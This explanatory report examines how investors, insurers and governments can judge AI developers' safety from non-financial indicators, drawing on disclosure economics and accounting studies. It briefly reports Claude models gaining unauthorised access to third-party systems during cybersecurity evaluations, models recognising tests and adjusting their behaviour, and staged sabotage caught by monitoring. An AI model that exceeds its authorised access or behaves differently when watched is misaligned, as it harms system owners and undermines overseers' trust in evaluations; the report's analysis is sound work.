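# Judging AI developers' future safety from non-financial indicators

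## What outsiders are trying to judge, and from which signs

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many outsiders have to judge how safely one of these companies will behave over the next year. An investor does this before buying shares, an insurer before writing a policy, and a bank before connecting a model to its payment systems. Accounts and past record, the usual starting points for judging most companies, don't help much with a developer's safety, so outsiders look at other signs, such as how many people work on safety, how the models behave in tests and who has the authority to stop a release.

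Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic's blockbuster IPO*, the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against roughly $1.2 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $693 million. An investor can use such figures to forecast revenue, but not to work out whether Anthropic's models will break into a stranger's computers. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), by Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes four times when Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems during cybersecurity evaluations that an outside partner conducted. Investigators traced the incidents to test environments that nobody had configured or secured properly, and to miscommunication between Anthropic and its partner,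 which an income statement would not show.

The past record has a different weakness. The industry is young, and the outcomes people fear most, such as a model helping someone to kill thousands with a biological weapon, have never happened. Suppose a developer has gone five years without a catastrophe, and catastrophes strike at random at a constant yearly rate r. The chance of five clean years is then e^(−5r), which drops below 5% only once r exceeds 0.6. So at the usual 95% level, an outsider can rule out only that the company causes an average of more than three catastrophes every five years, which is almost no information. The constant rate is also a generous assumption, since each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that people understand the most capable systems least because those systems are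 new.

### What the terms mean

Outsiders want to forecast a developer's *safety performance*, meaning how often and how badly its systems or practices cause, or nearly cause, serious harm over a stated period. Anthropic's safety performance for 2026 would include the number of break-ins by its models that year and the damage each one did. A *non-financial indicator* is any measured or observed fact about a company that isn't an accounting figure. One example, which The Korea Times also mentions, is Anthropic's decision to give six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have. Anthropic's spending on chips doesn't count, because it is an accounting figure.

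The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, sorts indicators by timing. It defines *lagging indicators* as measures of how often events occurred in the past, such as the four break-ins. *Leading indicators* change before the outcome does. OSHA's *Leading Indicators*, a guide for employers, calls them proactive, preventive and predictive measures. For example, a developer might stage acts of sabotage by its own models and record what share its monitoring catches. Safety professionals disagree about the boundary between the two kinds. According to OSHA's *leading indicators meeting summary*, some place both on a single spectrum, and others complained that there is no clear, widely held definition of a leading indicator. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are hard to classify. A model that escapes its test environment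 and then touches nothing has already misbehaved, so a count of such escapes is lagging. But near misses are often early warnings of real failures, a lesson that Brundage and colleagues take from aviation and other safety-critical engineering, so the same count may also be leading.

Incident counts should be divided by *exposure*, the amount of activity that could produce an incident, such as the number of agents a developer runs or the hours people use them. Four break-ins in forty evaluations would be much more alarming than four in forty thousand. The measure of exposure also has to match the type of incident. All four break-ins happened in evaluations, so dividing them by customer use, which has presumably grown a great deal along with revenue, would make Anthropic look safer without good reason.

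*Predictive validity* is how well an indicator measured now matches an outcome observed later. To measure it for safety staffing, someone would record each developer's safety headcount in January, count incidents per unit of exposure in December, and see how closely the two rankings agree. Very few developers are available for this comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparative grading by a non-profit, covers nine. With nine companies, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a real but moderate relationship would probably go undetected.

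In accounting, a description is verifiable if competent, independent observers could broadly agree that it is faithful, as the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Verifiability* explains. The claim "Our safety team has 200 members" meets this criterion fairly well, because two examiners with the payroll would differ only over borderline cases, such as an engineer who builds content filters. The claim "We have a strong safety culture" does not meet it. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Accounting Standards and Guidance* records some accountants' worry that the criterion is too weak, because observers can agree on a figure without being reasonably certain of it. This problem is acute for AI test scores, since everyone who reruns a test may get the same number and still have little idea what it implies about the model in real use.

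*Assurance* is the defined level of confidence an independent examiner gives that a statement is correct. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI. At the lowest, examiners rely heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest level.

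Information is *material* if omitting or misstating it could reasonably change the decisions of a report's main readers. *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide from the non-profit Partnership on AI, distinguishes two kinds of materiality. Financial materiality concerns investors, lenders and other creditors, while impact materiality concerns readers who want to know about effects on people, society and the environment. The four break-ins are plainly material to a government deciding whether to regulate such evaluations, but whether they are material to a shareholder depends on how much they eventually cost Anthropic.

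### From sign to incident, and from incident to money

A shareholder who uses a safety indicator therefore depends on two separate links. The indicator has to match later incidents (the incident link), and incidents have to change the developer's cash flow (the cash link). A simple product keeps them apart:

expected cost of incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × cost to the developer per incident

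Safety indicators are evidence about the middle term. Courts, customers and regulators largely settle the last one.

An indicator can predict incidents very well and still be of almost no use to a shareholder, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer's agents work ten million hours a year and break into someone's system once every million hours, and each break-in costs the developer $2 million. The expected cost is $20 million a year. If an indicator correctly predicts that the rate will double, the owners of those systems face twenty break-ins instead of ten, which is very bad for them. But for a company with Anthropic's revenue, the extra $20 million is about a tenth of one percent of six months' sales.

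It is unclear how strongly safety failures affect a developer's finances. Business Today lists the ways a serious failure could cost a developer money: litigation, regulatory intervention, reputational damage and restrictions on deployment. Zhang thinks that safety failures have so far lacked direct financial consequences, which is partly why the public has not pushed harder for regulation. She expects stock-market listings to change this by tying people's pensions to developers' share prices. Both arguments are about what could happen, and neither includes a figure. Analysis in The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* raised the possibility that investors will apply a higher risk premium to AI companies, so that fear alone would raise those companies' cost of capital before any incident.

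Other signs can bring in money without predicting incidents. Anthropic has obtained an outside "responsible AI" certification. Brundage and colleagues expect audit credentials to help developers win contracts, particularly with governments and regulated industries. A certificate could keep helping developers win contracts for years even if certified developers had as many incidents as uncertified ones.

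For shareholders, an indicator that correctly predicts fewer incidents may also predict lower earnings, at least for a while, because stronger safeguards and delayed releases cost money. A developer can also suffer for somebody else's accident. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2008 Chinese milk scandal as failures that damaged whole industries, including careful companies. Even an investor in the most careful developer is therefore exposed to accidents at other developers, and no indicator of the careful developer's own conduct will capture that risk.

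### Who relies on the signs

Shareholders decide whether to buy, hold or sell, and at what price, so they need both links. Lenders need both too, but they get none of the upside. They want to know whether anything could happen before the loan falls due that would stop the developer from repaying it. Insurers decide whether to offer cover, at what premium and with which exclusions, and they care about the incidents their policies would pay for. Some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, according to Brundage and colleagues, because the risks are novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised.

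Business customers choose which model to license and how much to let it do. They worry about incidents that would affect their own operations, and that a court may later find them negligent for trusting the model, since nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care. Governments decide what to buy, what to require by law and when to step in. They care almost entirely about the incident link, because the victims of a very serious incident may be neither shareholders nor customers. Prospective employees decide whether to join, and risk years of work and often share-based pay if they judge wrongly. Partnership on AI leaves them off its list of audiences, although they can question a developer's staff in job interviews, a chance few shareholders get.

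The same guide rates how much each audience uses each kind of report. It marks incident reports as a primary source for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but of limited use to investors. System cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, are also a primary source for those four groups and only "relevant" for investors. These ratings are Partnership on AI's general judgement, not survey results. They are consistent with a weak link between incidents and a company's finances, since investors have had little reason to read about incidents that cost the company nothing. Partnership on AI wants this to change. Its *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* argues that financial filings and independent research are enough to price a company in more certain conditions, but that investors in AI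 need to know how companies oversee and manage risks that don't appear on a balance sheet.

### Candidate indicators

Researchers have proposed many signs that could fill the gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI systems take over AI research and whether humans can still supervise it. The table adapts several of these, including those on headcount, computing power, staged sabotage and permissions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the safety information that developers could pass to governments, each other and independent experts. The rows on tests before release, incidents and near misses follow that list. The row on stopping a release relies on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares safety frameworks, the policies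 developers publish on which risks they test for and what they will do when a threshold is reached. The row on boards follows Partnership on AI. The entries in the table's third column are all hypotheses.

| Group | Indicator | What it is supposed to predict | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Number and seniority of safety researchers | How much of the company's work people can understand and check | The developer; outsiders can estimate it from public sources |
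| Resources | Share of computing power that goes to safety research | Whether safeguards keep pace with capabilities | The developer; outsiders can make rough estimates of computing use |
| Resources | Hours that researchers spend checking the work of AI systems | Whether errors and sabotage get past review | The developer, if it tracks time at all |
| Process | Tests before release, including deliberate attempts to provoke harm | Dangerous abilities or weak safeguards that would otherwise surface in use | The developer and any outside testers; system cards contain part of it |
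| Process | Reporting of incidents, inside the company and to authorities | Whether the same fault happens again | The developer; governments that receive the reports |
| Measured results | Scores in tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | Harmful behaviour in real use | The developer and outside testers; system cards contain some scores |
| Measured results | Share of staged sabotage that the company's monitoring catches | Whether it would catch a real attempt | The developer |
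| Measured results | Attempts by AI systems to subvert real research work | A growing need for supervision, and eventual loss of control | The developer; a government could collect it in confidence |
| Measured results | Near misses | Later accidents of the same kind | The developer; sometimes a testing partner or the owner of the affected system |
| Governance | Who can stop a release, and on what conditions | Whether the company will give up revenue when a test goes badly | Safety frameworks for the rule; internal records for its use |
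| Governance | List of actions AI systems may take without human approval | How much damage one unsupervised error can do | The developer |
| Governance | Board oversight of AI risk, and executive pay that depends on it | Whether warnings reach people who can act on them | Company reports for the structure; board papers for the practice |

The developer appears in nearly every row of the last column, but developers publish little of this in formal reports. For *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell reviewed the most recent reports available in July 2025 from 25 technology companies and 25 others. They found almost no quantitative metrics and no formal disclosure of the risks of specific models. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, likewise conclude that investors lack information they could base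 a decision on. Outside testers see more than investors do, but Brundage and colleagues report that most get only the access an ordinary user has. Outsiders can study developers' published policies at length. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses those of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. A reader can confirm that a policy contains a condition for halting development, but not whether the company would act on it when a rival is about to launch.

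Several of these indicators are hard to interpret even with full access. Chan and colleagues note that a fall in the number of researchers could mean that AI systems have taken over their work, that fewer people are left to supervise, or both. Their metric for computing power is meant to detect automation, so an outsider who wanted to know the share used for safety would need the developer to classify its computing use in more detail, and to do so honestly. Counts of misbehaviour are even harder to interpret, because a developer that installs better monitoring will record more near misses, and a naive reader will mark it down for that.

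Chan and colleagues list several problems with test scores, which look firmer than other signs because they are numbers. Test questions leak into training data, results shift with the software around the model, and developers may leave out weak results. Models can also reach a test's ceiling, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, which could then no longer separate a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. The most capable models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so a good score for honesty may partly reflect a model's ability to detect testing. Chan and colleagues propose reading metrics in combination. If a developer lets AI systems into more of its high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work are rising, the two trends together are a much stronger warning than either alone.

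## When a disclosed indicator should be believed: the economic theory

Developers hold nearly all the data behind these indicators and mostly decide what to publish. An outsider reading a safety framework or a test score therefore has to ask why the company chose to publish it. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, usually with used cars, diamonds or job applicants as examples, and much of what they found applies to AI developers.

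### One price for careful and careless

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described a used-car market in which owners know the quality of their own cars but buyers know only the average. In his numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price p, and only owners who value their cars at less than p offer them. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. This is less than p at any price, so nobody trades.

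Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 struggled to buy medical insurance. Insurers couldn't solve the problem by charging more, because each increase drove away the healthiest applicants and left a sicker, more expensive group. Economists call this *adverse selection*, and it could happen to insurance for AI developers too. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 5% chance of a serious incident each year, and the other half are careless and have a 20% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart puts the risk at 12.5%, so it must charge at least $125 million for a policy that pays out $1 billion. Careful developers may decide to go without cover, because their expected claims are only $50 million each. The insurer would then have only careless customers and would have to charge $200 million.

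A single price also weakens the incentive to become safer because, as Akerlof noted, the returns to quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers. Suppose one of ten developers halves its risk from 5% to 2.5%. This saves the insurer $25 million a year in expected claims, but the industry average falls by only a quarter of a percentage point, so the developer's own premium falls by $2.5 million.

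### Why silence should count against a developer

A careful developer doesn't want to be judged as average, so it will prove its quality if it can do so cheaply. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the rest then have to disclose their quality too, a process economists call *unravelling*. His example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie because anybody can check the contents after the sale. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have earned more by printing "at least three". For the same reason, buyers should read "at least six" as exactly six. Because buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the label, the seller does best by printing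 the true number.

The argument holds even when the seller has no competitors and no track record. In Grossman's model, the seller is a monopolist who deals with buyers only once, and they infer what his silence means from his motives alone. The argument is therefore well suited to AI, where there are too few developers and too few years of evidence for outsiders to learn from experience what silent developers are usually hiding.

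Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell that something is missing, he responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom then limited how much the buyer can take in. If there are forty results, for example, and the buyer can absorb only ten, the salesman reports the ten best, and the buyer assumes that none of the other thirty is better than the worst of those ten. Readers of a system card can sensibly make the same assumption about unreported results, provided they know how many tests the developer ran.

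If unravelling worked perfectly, a law against lying would be enough, and governments wouldn't need to require disclosure. Grossman chose his assumptions partly to find out what a disclosure law could add to a law against lying. But developers publish little of what outsiders would like to know, and outsiders haven't concluded that every developer is as dangerous as possible, so some of the conditions for unravelling must not hold.

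### Innocent reasons for silence

Disclosure can be expensive, and in 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added that cost to the theory. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points. If companies below 20 stay silent, readers assume a silent company scores 10, the average for that group. A company scoring exactly 20 also ends up with 10 after paying to publish, so it does equally well either way. Only companies above 20 gain by publishing, so the rest stay silent.

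For an AI developer, the cost of disclosure can be large and unrelated to how careful the developer is. A detailed account of how a model failed a bioweapons test may help an attacker, and a description of the model's training may help a rival. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings, such as their own earnings forecasts. His explanation was that investors don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose. Silent companies are then a mixture of those with nothing to report and those hiding something bad. Keep the scores from 0 to 100, make publication free, and let q be the chance that a company has run the test at all. The cut-off t below which companies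 stay silent equals the average score that readers should expect from a silent company:

t = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (t/100)]

With q at 50%, t is about 41, so a developer that scores 30 can stay silent and readers will credit it with about 41. With q at 90%, t falls to about 24. A rule requiring every developer to run a named test, even without requiring it to publish the result, would therefore make silence much more revealing. Milgrom's result has the same weakness, because he assumed that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which an ordinary reader of a system card can't do.

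Investors' doubt about what a company knows also affects when it discloses. In Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer's model, from *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, a company can wait because investors don't know whether or when it learned something. Bad news about the market can trigger an immediate release and good news slows releases down, so announcements cluster. Dye and Sridharan (1995) describe a real case in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*. After Citibank disclosed how much of its lending to developing countries was in default, other banks made comparable disclosures. Anyone who dates AI incidents by their announcement could mistake such a cluster for a sudden decline in safety.

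These models are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for measuring their effects. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) surveyed the field and found no unifying theory, only highly stylised models that each examine a small part of the subject. The cut-offs of 20 and 41 come from an even simpler set-up.

### How far an indicator should move an estimate

In the earlier example, careful developers have a 5% yearly risk and careless ones have a 20% risk. Suppose 90% of the careful developers and 30% of the careless ones can show some indicator, such as a completed outside review. If 50 of 100 developers are careful, 45 careful and 15 careless developers show it, so three-quarters of those with the indicator are careful. The average risk among developers with the indicator is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.75%, compared with 12.5% for all 100. Among the 40 developers without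 it, only five are careful, and the average risk is about 18.1%.

The indicator is informative because 90% of careful developers show it and only 30% of careless ones do. If careless developers copy it until 90% of them show it too, half the developers with it are careless and the estimate stays at 12.5%. Outsiders would then learn nothing from the indicator, even if every company showing it had really completed its review.

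Readers can use an indicator without agreeing on how dangerous the industry is. Milgrom proved that news is good for every reader, whatever their prior beliefs, exactly when it becomes more likely as the underlying quality rises. On seeing the indicator, a reader who thinks that 80% of developers are careful will lower his estimate of the risk from 8% to about 6.2%, and one who thinks that only 20% are careful will lower hers from 17% to about 13.6%. A count of near misses doesn't meet Milgrom's condition, since better monitoring and worse conduct both raise it.

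Shareholders can put a price on the change in risk. If a serious incident costs the company $10 billion, the expected loss for the year is $1.25 billion at a risk of 12.5% and $875 million at 8.75%. The indicator is worth the difference, $375 million, to them, ignoring any extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. The developer's incentive to obtain it is larger, because investors who know about the indicator will assume a developer without it is riskier than average. They will put that developer's risk at 18.1% and its expected loss at about $1.81 billion, some $940 million more than for a developer that has the indicator. An indicator that only careful developers could show would be even more tempting to copy, since the gap would then be the full 15 percentage points, or $1.5 billion.

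### What a careless developer can copy

The disclosure models assume that a company can withhold information but can't lie about it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, mentions an audit as one thing that could justify this assumption. Much of what developers publish about safety has no such backing. Grossman's example of a claim that can't be checked is a doctor calling himself "the best ulcer doctor in the world", and a developer's claim to be deeply committed to safety is no easier to check.

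Economists use the term *cheap talk* for claims that people can make without expense or penalty and that nobody can verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much such claims can convey when the speaker knows something the listener doesn't. If the two have similar interests, the speaker can indicate roughly what is true. As their interests diverge, the message becomes vaguer, until the listener should ignore it. A developer wants investors to think it is safe no matter how dangerous it is, so investors learn nothing from its general assurances. But it may be frank with a security agency about an attempt to steal its models, because both want to prevent the theft.

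Dye wrote in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) that many studies assume managers' announcements aren't credible unless costly signals accompany them. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of such signals, employers can't see ability, but studying is easier for able workers, so they can study just long enough that others don't find it worthwhile to match them. This works even if the studying teaches them nothing. A signal must cost the worse type more than the reward for passing as the better type, and it must cost the better type less than that reward. In the example, a signal that completely separates careful from careless developers would have to cost a careless developer more than $1.5 billion and a careful one less.

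Public pledges fail this test most clearly, since a careless developer can promise to put safety first without giving anything up. A pledge is a little more informative if it names an act and a date, such as giving an outside tester each new model 30 days before release, because others can then notice a breach and punish it. A safety framework takes more work to write, but developers publish theirs, so a careless company can adapt a rival's. Following the framework is much harder, because the company has to run the tests and stop when a model crosses a threshold. A framework is therefore weak evidence until outsiders can see that the company has given something up to follow it.

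Both types of developer pay about the same fee for an audit, and any plausible fee is trivial next to $940 million, so paying it doesn't show which type a developer is. Their risk of a bad finding differs, and it depends on what the auditor sees and who controls the report. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A careless developer could limit the audit to its strongest area, look for a lenient auditor or suppress a bad result, in which case readers would again be unable to tell what its silence meant. It would find it much harder to pass as careful if the auditor had wide access and publication were guaranteed.

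A delayed release is better evidence than a document because it costs the developer money, but the cost may be too small to deter a careless developer. If a month's delay forgoes $400 million in sales, a careless developer that gains $940 million by looking careful still comes out $540 million ahead. The delay also has to cost a careless developer more than a careful one. It does if the careful developer spends the month fixing a fault and so avoids a later loss, while the careless one just waits. But a developer whose model is late for ordinary engineering reasons can call the delay a safety decision at no extra cost. A delay is most convincing when the model is finished, the company has already announced a release date and a rival is about to launch.

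Grossman's remedy for claims that nobody can check is a warranty, a promise to pay if something observable goes wrong. In his model, buyers treat anything less than full cover as a sign of poor quality. For example, a promise to pay customers $1 billion after a serious incident would cost a careful developer an average of $50 million a year and a careless one $200 million, so it meets Spence's requirement that a signal cost the worse type more. But developers are unlikely to offer full cover, because a customer can make an AI incident much more likely by giving a model access to systems it doesn't need, whereas Grossman assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of a breakdown. A warranty also covers losses only up to the amount the developer is able to pay.

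### Harm that falls outside the company

Suppose a serious incident does $100 billion of harm, and the company still bears $10 billion of it. Cutting the annual risk from 12.5% to 8.75% is then worth $3.75 billion a year to society as a whole, but only $375 million a year to shareholders. The share price therefore reflects a tenth of the benefit, even if investors interpret the indicator perfectly.

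Limited liability is one reason for the gap. Victims can't pursue shareholders' houses or savings, so shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. In 1986, the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell analysed the consequences as the *judgment-proof problem*. A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has roughly the same incentives as if that harm couldn't exceed its assets. It takes too little care and has little reason to buy insurance against damages it would never pay. For example, a safeguard that makes a careless developer careful might cost $2 billion a year and lower expected harm by $15 billion. If it lowers the shareholders' expected loss by only $1.5 billion, they are $500 million better off without it.

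A company can also avoid paying without going bankrupt if victims can't prove which model harmed them or if a law limits the damages. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, another technology whose accidents could cause more harm than any industry could compensate for. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, but Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap doesn't limit the harm itself.

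They also give a reason to expect developers to bear more of the cost than the industry's current habits suggest. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which can be stricter than what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court held that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, although tugs commonly went without one. Such rulings could raise the share of ordinary harm that a developer pays for, but they can't make it pay more than it has. If a $100 billion disaster would already exceed that amount, an indicator that distinguishes it from a $1 trillion disaster is worth nothing to shareholders, even though it may matter greatly to a government.

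### When an indicator earns a reward

When investors, insurers and governments reward developers for doing well on an indicator, they also change what developers do. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. According to the biographical article *Paul Milgrom*, they reasoned that a stronger incentive for one kind of effort can lead someone to neglect others that matter. For example, teachers who are paid for test results may put less effort into whatever the tests leave out. The best contract may therefore attach only a weak reward to the measured task, even if the measure is accurate.

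Something similar could happen if investors began to reward good scores on a published test for deception. A careful developer with a hundred safety engineers might move forty of them from monitoring its own AI agents to improving its score. Careless developers would work on their scores too, and once 90% of both types had a good score, having one would leave the estimate at 12.5%. If the reduced monitoring also raised the careful developers' risk from 5% to 8%, the true average risk would rise to 14%, even though published scores had improved across the industry.

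In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers relied on them for control. This problem, now known as *Goodhart's law*, is most damaging for indicators that correlate with safety but don't contribute to it. Careful developers may publish more safety papers, but if papers are rewarded, developers will mostly publish more of them without becoming more careful. The share of staged sabotage attempts that a developer's monitoring catches is a more robust indicator, because a company that raises it honestly ends up with better monitoring. Even so, the company may prepare only for the kinds of sabotage it expects examiners to stage.

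One response to Goodhart's law is to use several indicators that are hard to copy, and to change them over time. For example, three independent indicators might each be shown by 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones. The odds that a developer showing all three is careful are then 27 to 1, and its estimated risk is about 5.5%. If careless developers learn to show one of the three as often as careful ones do, the other two still bring the estimate down to 6.5%. But if the indicators are not independent, and every developer either passes all three or fails all three, the second and third add no information and the estimate stays at the 8.75% given by one indicator.

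Changing the indicators gives developers less reason to prepare for any particular one. If an examiner draws ten tests at random from a secret list of a thousand, a developer can do little except improve across the whole range. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors be able to define their own measures, instead of validating those a company has preselected, and that they protect their criteria from gaming. But nobody can find out whether an indicator predicts incidents if it is dropped after a year, and evidence already builds up slowly with so few developers. A compromise would be to keep a few indicators fixed for many years and attach rewards only to the ones that change, so developers have less reason to distort the fixed ones.

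## Whether non-financial indicators predict company performance: statistical studies

The calculations above assume that careful developers show an indicator more often than careless ones. Nobody has enough data on AI developers to check whether this is true of any real indicator. Accounting researchers have run similar checks in other industries since the 1990s, usually by testing whether customer satisfaction or another non-financial measure predicts a company's later profits.

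### Mobile phones, banks and hotels

Early mobile-phone companies spent heavily on networks and on winning customers years before they recouped the money, so a company with excellent prospects could report a loss. Amir and Lev (1996), in *Value-relevance of nonfinancial information*, compared the accounts of independent mobile-phone companies with their share prices. On their own, earnings, book values and cash flows were largely irrelevant to the price. Two non-financial figures were highly relevant: the population of the areas a company could serve, a proxy for its room to grow, and its market penetration, the share of those people who had signed up. Earnings helped explain prices once Amir and Lev combined them with these figures. That makes sense, because a loss is less worrying when a company still has many potential customers to sign up.

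Shevlin (1996), in a published comment titled *The value-relevance of nonfinancial information*, treated Amir and Lev's paper as evidence about fast-changing, science-based companies, a description that also fits AI developers. But Amir and Lev measured *value relevance*, the accounting term for whether a figure is associated with the share price. A close association suggests that investors used the figure, or something related to it, but not that they were right to. According to Bonacchi (2015), studies of non-financial indicators typically compare them with share prices and returns from the same period, and only a few test later performance. If investors believed that a large safety team prevents incidents, the team's headcount would be associated with share prices even if the belief were false.

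Investors sometimes pay more for a company because of claims no one has tested yet. A vice-president of GE Capital told Wharton Magazine in the 1990s that Morgan Stanley had raised its estimate of General Electric's share price by almost 20% because of what GE reported about its quality programme. According to the same article, McKinsey found that nearly two-thirds of the quality programmes it examined had stalled or fallen short.

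Ittner and Larcker (1998), in *Are nonfinancial measures leading indicators of financial performance?*, tested whether customer satisfaction predicts financial performance. They studied individual customers of a telecommunications company, branches of a bank, and companies graded by the American Customer Satisfaction Index, a telephone survey of consumers. Higher satisfaction was associated with better later financial performance at all three levels, according to the summary by Chen, Martin and Merchant (2008) in *Testing a Business Model Including Nonfinancial Measures in the Homebuilding Industry*. Satisfaction was also associated with a higher market value in manufacturing and financial services, but with a lower one in retail, perhaps because shops have to spend money on staff or discounts to please customers.

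Later researchers disagreed about whether investors overlook the index. Claes Fornell and colleagues reported in 2006 that share prices didn't react when the scores came out, but that a trading rule based on the scores earned substantial long-run returns. In 2009, Robert Jacobson and Natalie Mizik found that the index had little ability to predict unusual returns, except at a small group of internet companies.

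*An empirical investigation of an incentive plan that includes nonfinancial performance measures* (Banker, Potter and Srinivasan, 2000) used 72 months of data from 18 hotels run by one company. Guest satisfaction was significantly associated with later financial performance and contained information about it that past financial results didn't. Both non-financial and financial performance improved after the company introduced a bonus plan that included non-financial measures.

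The satisfaction scores may have kept their meaning after bonuses depended on them, despite Goodhart's law, because guests, not managers, give the scores, and the obvious way to raise them is to run a better hotel. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are Nonfinancial Metrics Good Leading Indicators of Future Financial Performance?* describes how frontline staff can also reach a satisfaction target by giving products and services away. And an improvement that follows a new bonus plan may have causes other than the plan.

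### Two surveys of the same builder's customers

Chen, Martin and Merchant studied a large private homebuilder in the western United States, which they call IJK Homes. They had data on more than 200 housing projects between 2001 and 2004. Unusually, IJK used satisfaction scores from two research firms. A national firm sent the same questionnaire to the customers of every large builder once a year, so some people answered a few months after buying and others more than a year later. A specialist firm based its questions on what IJK had led buyers to expect, and surveyed them 30 days, five months and 11 months after purchase.

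Only the specialist's scores predicted the builder's financial results. The five-month score and the part of the 30-day score covering sales, construction and customer service were associated with higher revenue and profit a year later. Most of the specialist's scores were also associated with lower warranty costs six months later. The national firm's score predicted neither profit nor warranty costs. Both firms' scores were associated with more recommendations to friends, but buyers reported those recommendations in the same questionnaires, so this is weak evidence that satisfaction is a leading indicator of recommendations.

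The regression tables in an earlier version, *Are All Nonfinancial Performance Measures Created Equal?* (Chen, Martin and Merchant, 2007), show how weak some of these relationships were. The main 30-day score accounted for 46% of the variation in how strongly buyers intended to recommend IJK, but less than 3% of the variation in how many recommendations they reported making. The models of warranty costs explained less than 8% of the variation six months ahead and less than 4% a year ahead. A builder with 200 projects can profit from such a weak relationship by gaining a little on each, but an investor judging a single company learns very little from it.

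The comparison between the two surveys was also uneven. To predict warranty costs a year ahead, the researchers had 207 observations of the specialist's home-quality score but only 51 of the national score. The home-quality score was barely significant at the lenient 10% level. An equally strong relationship would have been far from significant with 51 observations, so the national score could have predicted costs just as well and still failed this test, although its estimated relationship with costs was close to zero. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the specialist's questions from the effect of its timing.

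### Why the results conflict

Part of the explanation is that higher satisfaction eventually stops raising profit. At IJK, returns began to diminish at a score of about 95% in the 30-day survey, 90% in the five-month survey and 80% in the 11-month survey. When Chen and colleagues sorted the 11-month scores into ten groups from lowest to highest, average profit rose through the first eight groups and dropped significantly in the ninth. IJK nevertheless raised its managers' bonuses by 2% for every percentage point above 90%, a range in which two of the three surveys showed diminishing returns.

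With safety measures, by contrast, later improvements can matter more than earlier ones. If a developer's monitoring catches 50% of sabotage attempts by its models, raising that by one percentage point reduces the number that get through from 50 in 100 to 49. If it already catches 98%, the same improvement halves the number that get through, from 2 in 100 to 1. A grading system that gives equal credit for every point would therefore badly undervalue the last few.

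How well satisfaction predicts performance also varies between industries and between companies within them. For the article in MIT Sloan Management Review, the researchers combined satisfaction scores, executive pay and financial results for American companies from 1994 to 2010, a total of 465 company-years. They estimated how well each company's satisfaction score predicted its return on assets the following year, after allowing for past returns, company size and sales growth. Satisfaction was a strong positive indicator at a telecommunications company, a weak one at a professional services firm and a negative one at a chemical company, where raising it presumably cost more than it earned. These estimates need some caution because there are at most 17 annual observations for each company.

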